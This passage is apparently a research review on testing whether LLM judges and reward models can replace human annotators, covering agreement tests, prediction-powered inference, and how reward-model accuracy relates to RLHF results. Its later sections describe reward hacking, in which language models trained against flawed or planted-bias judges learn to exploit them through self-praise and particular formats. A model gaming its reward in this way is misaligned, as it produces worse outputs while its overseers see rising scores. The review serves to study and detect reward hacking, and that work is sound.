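Omar and colleagues compared their test with the Statistical Turing Test, which He and colleagues proposed in 2025. That test replaces all of one annotator's labels with the model's, repeats this for each annotator, and compares the average agreement of the mixed panels with that of the human panel. A model passes only if agreement neither falls nor rises by more than the margin. A model can therefore fail because it is more consistent than people, which makes sense if the labels are meant to preserve human variation but not if the evaluator only wants a cheap and accurate annotator.

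### How bad can a passing model be?

The margins are easier to compare as raw agreement on balanced two-way choices. A panel of two people and a model contains one human–human pair and two human–model pairs. If R_hm is the chance-corrected agreement between the model and a person, and the model uses the labels as often as people do, then

R_m = (R_h + 2R_hm)/3.

Substituting this into the AltRA-Test formula with c = 0.1 shows that, with enough data, a model passes if

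R_hm > R_h − 0.15(1 − R_h).

On balanced pairs, this means the model may disagree with people up to 15% more often than they disagree with one another.

When three people judge every pair, the difference between the two rates in step 3 equals the held-out person's raw agreement with the other two minus the model's raw agreement with those two. A margin of 0.1 in the Alternative Annotator Test is therefore ten percentage points of agreement.

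The table gives the lowest agreement with people that a model could have and still expect to pass, if the sample were very large.

| Agreement between two people | Alternative Annotator Test, margin 0.1 | Alternative Annotator Test, margin 0.2 | AltRA-Test, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5% | 48.5% | 38.5% | 52.3% |
| 65% | 55% | 45% | 59.8% |
| 73% | 63% | 53% | 69.0% |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | 77.0% |
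| 90% | 80% | 70% | 88.5% |

When two people agree on less than 70% of pairs, as is common in preference data, a coin toss would pass the Alternative Annotator Test at a margin of 0.2, given enough items. Calderon and colleagues recognize the general problem and advise researchers to always report human agreement and, when it is low, to use more items and a margin below 0.1.

A coin toss would pass the AltRA-Test in a large sample only if human alpha were below 0.13. Similarly, Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a random LLM never passed when human agreement was above 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

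The Hong Kong data fall short of that, at 0.170. By the formula above, swapping in GPT-4 would raise the panel's agreement to about 0.20, and the margin would be 0.083. GPT-4 would probably pass, since the standard error of the change is only about 0.04, but the annotators it matched would be ones who agreed little with each other.

### Results for 18 LLM judges

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLM judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, although not every judge could handle every format. With the default prompt, 71 of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%) passed. With the best prompt for each combination, 95 (47%) passed.

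The 47% is probably a little too high. A judge counted as passing if any of up to five prompting methods passed on the same data, and each extra attempt adds to the chance of a false pass. A developer who wants to try several prompts should choose one using separate items before running the test.

Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every judge passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none did on the persuasiveness of arguments, where human agreement was 0.31, or on the intensity of loneliness in a text, where it was 0.90. High human agreement therefore doesn't make people easy to replace. On the loneliness data, substituting even the best judge reduced the panel's agreement to 0.61.

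Most of the datasets in which people chose between AI outputs had human agreement below 0.2. It was 0.12 for both generated images and landing pages, 0.04 for generated video and 0.01 for synthetic speech. MultiPref, which compares chatbot responses, was higher at 0.28. Developers use preference data to train and test reward models, so these low figures make it harder to justify replacing human annotators on the grounds that a model matches human agreement.

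One dataset, CIFAR-10H, had independent correct answers for its labelled photographs. Individual people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works on a task with clear answers, but it is much less informative about tasks where people disagree over what makes an answer good.

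#### Are 100 items enough?

Omar and colleagues say that about 100 items are often enough. In their simulations, LLMs that were more accurate than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Among real judges that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111.

A preference test may need many more items. The main simulations used four labels, and Omar and colleagues note that tasks with two labels require more items. The pass rates also exclude models exactly as good as people. A rough calculation can assume that each pair has three annotators, who agree with one another 73% of the time, and that all pairs are equally hard. A model as accurate as a typical annotator would then need about 750 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing. A model that matched the latent answer on 90% of pairs, compared with 84% for a person, would need about 150.

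A failure on 100 pairs is therefore weak evidence against a reward model. It may just mean that the developer collected too few labels.

### Testing a reward model

Both teams tested language models that produce labels, not reward models that produce scores. This makes little difference for pairwise choices, because the evaluator can treat the higher-scoring response as the reward model's choice. For ties or graded preferences, the evaluator again needs cut-offs chosen on separate data.

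Calderon and colleagues suggest a version for rankings that replaces each label with a rank and measures how far the model's ranks are from people's. When testing a reward model, the evaluator should rank only responses to the same prompt together, because scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale.

As before, the evaluator should resample whole prompts, not individual pairs. The test annotators should be people who didn't supply the model's training labels, since the reward models of Ouyang and colleagues matched new annotators less often than the ones whose labels they were trained on.

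With a reward model, a developer has fewer ways to keep trying until something passes than with an LLM judge, because a reward model usually has no instructions to reword and scores each response separately.

The OpenAI summarisation results show that a test like this can require a lot of data. On Reddit summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model, people disagreed with one another on 29.2% of pairs and with the reward model on 30.3%. The AltRA-Test margin would allow the reward model up to 33.6%. Its rate is below that limit by only about one standard error, mostly because the human rate is imprecise. The results are therefore consistent with a reward model good enough to replace an annotator, but there isn't enough data for it to pass the test.

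### Replacing one person or all of them

Both tests compare the model with a single typical annotator. But developers often collect three votes per pair and use the majority, and then want the model to replace all three annotators.

Replacing a whole panel of annotators requires a much better model. If each person independently matches the latent answer on 84% of pairs, a majority of three matches it on about 93%. A model that also matches it on 84% would pass either test in a large enough sample, but replacing the panel with it would raise the share of wrong labels from 7% to 16%. Running the same reward model three times wouldn't help, because it would give the same scores each time.

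An evaluator who plans to replace a panel of annotators should therefore compare the model with a panel. With six annotators per pair, for example, the evaluator could split them into two groups of three and check whether the model predicts one group's majority choice as well as the other group's majority does.

### Errors a passing model can still make

#### Minority views

A model can pass by agreeing with the largest group of annotators. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool of annotators in which a larger and a smaller group held different opinions. When the larger group dominated the pool, an LLM that followed the smaller one rarely passed, even if it was less noisy than the human annotators.

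Omar and colleagues then looked at DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four LLMs passed the test against the whole pool. When they repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators, and one of them also failed in two other groups.

Omar and colleagues conclude that testing by group revealed a misalignment that the pooled test missed. I think this is plausible but uncertain. Failing a non-inferiority test doesn't show that a model is worse than people, and with 13 tests per model, there are many chances to fail one by a small amount. Latinx annotators also had the highest agreement of any group, at 0.25, so the models had to meet a higher standard for that group. More labels from Latinx annotators would help settle the question.

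#### Errors that people share

Neither test can detect a mistake that both the model and most annotators make. In the earlier example of annotators who liked long answers, two annotators agreed on 72.5% of pairs.

Suppose a rule that always picks the longer response replaces one of the annotators. The rule agrees with annotators on 95% of the half where the longer response is better and 65% of the other half, or 80% overall. With enough pairs, it would easily pass both tests. But it picks the better response in only 50% of pairs, while the annotators do so in 65%.

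Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score on their measure for comparing judges. In this example, the length rule predicts the majority vote every time. Only a test against known errors, or against experts who take more time, can catch this problem.

#### New tasks and new responses

When a model passes an agreement test, the result applies to items like those tested. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people only on the Hong Kong texts, but they also used it to judge which of two texts was less hateful. People might agree with each other much more about hate speech, so GPT-4 could have matched them better on that task or fallen further short.

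Even small changes to a task can affect whether an LLM passes. Calderon and colleagues found that every LLM they tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on features involving colour, but the LLMs did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

It also matters whether people or AI systems wrote the responses. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the Alternative Annotator Test to LLM judges of German law exams. People grade these exams inconsistently. In an earlier study cited in the paper, 23 graders marked 15 exams, and the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Two of the six LLM judges passed the test on solutions written by people. But the benchmark is mainly meant for grading solutions from 12 AI systems, and these may be fluent in ways that mislead a judge. Only a third of the 45 solutions in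 the validation set came from AI systems, so it would be hard to test the judges on those separately.

A reward model that matches human agreement on a fixed set of responses may also become unreliable once developers optimise another model against its scores.

### Keeping some of the human labels

An evaluator who can't justify replacing human annotators entirely can still use a model to reduce the number of human labels needed. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap model labels with a small random sample of human ones. It uses the human labels to estimate and remove the model's average error.

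Say a developer wants to know how often people prefer system X to system Y. A reward model scores 10,000 pairs and scores X higher on 58% of them. People judge a random 500 of the same pairs and prefer X on 52%, while the model scores X higher on 57% of those 500. The model overstates X's win rate by five points on those 500 pairs, so the corrected estimate is 58% − 5% = 53%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, provided the 500 pairs are a random sample of the 10,000, but a bad model makes it less precise. If the reward model matches people on 75% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 500 human votes alone have a standard error of 2.2 points, so using the model doesn't improve precision.

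A later version, PPI++, fixes this by giving the model less weight when its labels are less informative. With the best weight, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and people's. On balanced pairs, ρ equals kappa, or 2A − 1, where A is the model's agreement with people. The table assumes model labels are free and unlimited.

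| Model's agreement with human votes | Human labels needed, simple correction | Human labels needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 160% | 96% |
| 70% | 120% | 84% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 40% | 36% |
| 95% | 20% | 19% |

A reward model with 75% agreement, about the level of recent published results, would reduce the number of human labels needed by a quarter, for example from 2,000 to 1,500. GPT-4 in the Hong Kong comparison would have reduced it by about 5%.

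Disagreement among people limits the savings further. Even a model that predicted the exact share of people who preferred each response couldn't predict individual votes perfectly. On balanced pairs with one vote each, its maximum saving equals the kappa between two people, which is 46% if people agree on 73% of pairs and 17% for the Hong Kong texts.

Prediction-powered inference also doesn't fully replace annotators. It corrects an average, such as a win rate, but doesn't show which of the 10,000 individual choices were wrong, so it doesn't help a developer who wants a reward model to pick the best response for each user.

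#### Judging a model that is better than the judge

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives another limit for questions with right and wrong answers. An LLM judge marks another model's answers as right or wrong, and experts check a sample of the marks. If the judge's marks are correct no more often than the other model's answers, no method of correcting for the judge's errors can reduce the number of expert checks needed by more than half.

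Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A judge that marked every answer as right would be 90% accurate, but its marks would give no information about which answers were wrong. The most informative judge with 90% accuracy would reject all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. The squared correlation between its marks and the true labels would be 0.44, so it would save at most 44% of the expert labels.

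In general, if the evaluated model has accuracy p, and the judge has the same accuracy and is better than a coin toss, the largest possible saving is

1 − 1/(2p).

The saving in expert labels approaches one half as p approaches 1, and is only 29% when p is 0.7. A judge more accurate than the model could save more. But developers often want to evaluate a new system that may be better than any available judge. If it is, they would still need at least half as many expert labels as they would without a judge.

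## Does measured agreement hold once the reward model is used for training or selection?

An agreement test measures a reward model's average performance on pairs collected in advance. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning instead search for the highest-scoring responses, which include bad responses that the model overrates. In most published experiments, more accurate reward models have led to better results, but models with similar accuracy have also led to very different results.

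### A rare flaw that selection finds

Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives the top score to the worst 1% of them. A random pair contains exactly one of these bad responses 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of the time, and the model gets every such pair wrong. Its accuracy on random pairs is therefore about 98%.

If the same model picks the best of 100 responses, it chooses well only when none of the 100 is one of the bad ones. The probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the user gets one of the worst responses 63% of the time.

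A second reward model makes many more mistakes, but they are random. Its scores equal the true quality plus independent, normally distributed errors, which reduce its pairwise accuracy to 75%. The table gives the average quality of each model's picks, in standard deviations above the average response, assuming quality is also normally distributed.

| Responses to choose from | Chance that the flawed model picks a bad one | Average pick, flawed model (98% accurate) | Average pick, noisy model (75% accurate) |
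|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.77 | 1.77 |

As the flawed model is given more responses to choose from, its picks improve up to about a dozen responses and then get worse. With 100, they are worse on average than a response chosen at random. This is overoptimisation, in which optimising more strongly for a high score eventually lowers the quality the score was supposed to measure.

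Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it trains the language model to write high-scoring responses more often. A flaw that affects 1% of responses before training could affect most of them afterwards.

### Evidence that accuracy predicts the result

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine reward models, one for each copy, and had people compare the results. Llama first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model's highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers trained each copy on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not involve reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on answers from the nine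 trained models and three unmodified ones.

Training with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised the language model's Arena score from 1178 to 1216. On the usual scale, that means winning about 55% of comparisons with the original. Training with four of the nine reward models left the language model slightly below its original score, though within the margin of error.

The researchers compared these outcomes with scores on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which includes 16,038 human votes. Accuracy on the human votes predicted the outcome better than any of their other measures, and the benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with the final Arena scores. The correlation for accuracy rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because training exploits weaknesses that don't show up in an average.

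This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but nine reward models are too few to establish how much. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 would be about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures tends to exaggerate its predictive power. DPO also used responses written before training, so the language model couldn't be trained on new responses that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods may carry a higher risk of overoptimisation. Their separate best-of-N tests on coding problems did show overoptimisation, with many reward models choosing worse programs as the number of candidates grew towards 32.

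Malik and colleagues studied selection and reinforcement learning separately. For selection, they had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt, using prompts from seven standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to selection among 16 responses, at least on tasks like these.

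Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. But some of the highest-scoring reward models raised it much less, because they came from a different base model than the language model or had learned from different prompts. They conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

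They also reported the best version saved during each run, so a run that improved and then collapsed could look as good as one that kept improving. The experiment therefore isn't a strong test for overoptimisation.

### Why ranking systems requires less

A reward model can be good enough to rank chatbots but not to train one. Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models' rankings of 20 chatbots with the human ranking. How closely a reward model's ranking matched the human one had almost no correlation with the results of training with that model. With so few reward models, the true correlation could still be moderate, but there are good reasons to expect the two tasks to differ.

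Random errors on individual pairs largely cancel out in a ranking. In the same benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, matched 62.6% of human votes and had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a different prompt, matched more votes (65.3%) but had a lower correlation (0.85).

The chatbots in such a ranking also haven't learned to exploit the model that judges them. The reward model with the 1% flaw would rank them accurately if each produced the bad responses about 1% of the time. But a chatbot trained on that model's scores might produce far more of these responses and rise to the top of the ranking. Developers therefore shouldn't use the same reward model to both train and evaluate a system.

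Selection is harder than ranking because the model has to get the top response right. In RMB, Zhou and colleagues found that Starling-RM-34B ordered 77.4% of helpfulness pairs correctly but put the best response above every listed alternative only 60.4% of the time. Part of this drop reflects the lower chance baseline. They also found that scores on the best-response test predicted how well reward models selected responses on other benchmarks better than pairwise scores did.

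### When equal accuracy leads to different results

Overoptimisation is hard to study with human preferences because nobody can ask people about every response a model might write. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) therefore used a reward model in place of people. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. They then treated each model in turn as the "golden" model, whose scores counted as true quality, and used each of the other nine as an approximation of it, which gave 90 combinations.

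For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the imperfect reward model achieved:

(golden score after optimising the imperfect model − starting score) / (golden score after optimising the golden model − starting score).

The Spearman correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy helped predict the share, especially for selection, but reward models with similar accuracy could achieve quite different shares of the improvement. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent experiments would.

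Wen and colleagues also calculated what should happen if a reward model's scores were the golden scores plus independent, normally distributed errors. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Under these assumptions, best-of-N achieves a share ρ of the possible improvement, whatever the number of candidates. An accuracy of 60% gives 31% of the possible improvement, 75% gives 71%, and 90% gives 95%. A developer could then calculate the benefit of selection from the accuracy alone.

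The experiments didn't follow this pattern consistently. With one golden model, quality hardly fell as selection became stronger, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly all the imperfect models. If errors were independent, stronger selection would always help, so some of the errors must have been concentrated among high-scoring responses, like the 1% flaw. The problem may be worse in practice, because human preferences could differ from a reward model in more ways than these ten closely related models differed from one another.

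### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most accurate reward models weren't the best for training language models. The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Each reward model scored relevance, factuality or completeness, and the researchers saved versions from different stages of its training to get a range of accuracies.

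| Quality scored | Accuracy of the reward models used for training | Accuracy of the reward model that judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For each of the three qualities, the best language models were trained with moderately accurate reward models. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

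The result is weaker than the title suggests. The reward models that judged the answers were hardly more accurate than the best ones used in training, and no people compared the results. The search is also more likely to pick a reward model from the middle of the range than the most accurate one, because there are many in the middle. If 20 reward models were equally useful, the most accurate one would come first only one time in 20.

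Still, the reward models differed in more than accuracy. On relevance, the one that produced the best language model gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one.

### Why the spread of rewards matters

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically why varied rewards can help. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. The algorithm makes a response more likely if its score is above the language model's average and less likely if it is below. If all the responses that the language model is likely to write get nearly the same score, training has little basis for favoring one over another.

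Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of four responses, A, B, C and D, with A the best and D the worst. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

| | A | B | C | D | Accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 100% | 0.000125 |
| Second reward model | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.90 | 83% | 0.45 |

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount that is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. The second model's variance is 3,600 times the first's, so the bound for the first model is about 15 times as high. The same bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's scores. For a simplified kind of language model, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost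 every pair wrong.

Multiplying the first model's scores by a constant would increase their variance, and developers often rescale rewards for this reason. But rescaling may not help if the model uses the rest of its range for other responses, such as by giving −1 to gibberish and about 0.9 to anything fluent. A language model that often writes gibberish would learn quickly from those scores, while one that already writes fluently would learn little. The best reward model therefore depends on the language model it trains, which accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can't measure.

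Razin and colleagues confirmed their main predictions in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on an imperfect reward model with widely spread scores gave better results than training on the true reward. But their argument is mainly about how quickly training works, and a wide spread can also make a language model learn the wrong thing faster, as it would if the bad 1% got very high scores. The spread doesn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores.

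### Reward hacking with a planted bias

Reward hacking occurs when a language model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in an LLM judge and recorded when a language model began to exploit them. The judge scored each response against written criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score and separately tracked the score without the bonus.

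The language model exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments. The combined score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. On one instruction-following task, the model began exploiting the bonus for certain words at about step 116, for a particular format at about step 301 and for self-praise at about step 478. It tended to exploit features sooner if they often appeared in good answers early in training.

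The damage also appeared on a separate instruction-following benchmark. The language model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus.

If hardly any of the original responses praised themselves, the judges with and without the bonus would have agreed almost perfectly before training, and an agreement test at that stage would have missed the flaw. However, the bonus was large and the clean score also came from an LLM judge, so the experiment shows how hacking can develop but not how often it happens with ordinary reward models.

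### Testing pairs on which reward models disagree

Choosing test pairs on which reward models disagree is one way to look for flaws before training. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. They calculated a model's score gap for a pair of responses by subtracting the second response's score from the first's. For any two models, they then looked for the pairs on which the models' gaps differed most. If one model gives two responses 0.9 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.8, the gaps are 0.7 and −0.5, which differ by 1.2.

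One study compared ten reward models on responses to 1,000 prompts. For each of the 45 possible pairings of models, it kept the ten pairs of responses that the two models disagreed on most. Claude Sonnet 4, an LLM judge, chose the better response in each of these 450 pairs. Its choices matched the majority of three researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 pairs, so people could usually tell which response was better.

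Agreement with the judge ranged from 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to 24.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures aren't comparable with accuracy on ordinary pairs because they cover only cases where two reward models preferred different responses. Exactly one of the two matches the judge in each case, so the average across all ten models has to be close to 50% (it was 49.9%). A model that scores 25% may still be right on most ordinary pairs, but when it disagrees with another model, the judge usually prefers the other model's choice.

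The ranking was very different from the one on RewardBench 2, which suggests that disputed pairs reveal weaknesses that a fixed benchmark misses. Luo and colleagues didn't test whether their ranking predicts training results. It may not, because Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the clear winner, was one of the four reward models that failed to improve the language model in the Chatbot Arena experiment. The method also can't find a flaw that all the reward models share.

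Disputed pairs may be useful as training data too. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model further on 4,500 of them and report that its RewardBench 2 average rose by 3.1 points, but the six domain scores they list imply a gain of only 1.2 points.

### What human checks during training should sample

A test before training can't include responses the language model hasn't yet learned to write, so developers need to repeat human checks as training continues. Each check should use the current language model's responses to prompts in its training set. Razin and colleagues point out that these are the responses the reward model scores during RLHF.

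Wen and colleagues found that using responses from the language model they were about to train didn't consistently make accuracy more predictive. But those responses apparently came from the model before optimisation, so sampling later versions could still help.

The first sample should be random. Annotators compare the current model's responses with an earlier version's responses to the same prompts, without knowing which is which. If the reward keeps rising but people no longer prefer the newer responses, the developer has evidence of overoptimisation. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so the check can detect a large decline but not a small one.

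A second sample should come from the highest-scoring responses. Annotators would need to read about 300 random responses to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw that occurs in 1% of them, whereas every response in the top-scoring 1% would have it. Annotators should also compare high-scoring responses with middling ones, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on such pairs was the most informative for PPO. For best-of-N, the most informative pairs compare middling responses with poor ones.

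The developer can add pairs on which a second reward model disagrees with the first, and extra prompts from categories where the first is weak, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of average quality.

The checks have to continue until training ends. In the instruction-following experiments of Wang and colleagues, all three kinds of hacking began after step 100, so a check at that step would have missed them. Once hacking began, the exploited feature usually became much more common within 100 steps, so checks in a similar experiment would need to be less than 100 steps apart.

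Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the run is 64%. The developer should therefore decide in advance what result would stop training, and confirm any alarm with a fresh sample of responses.
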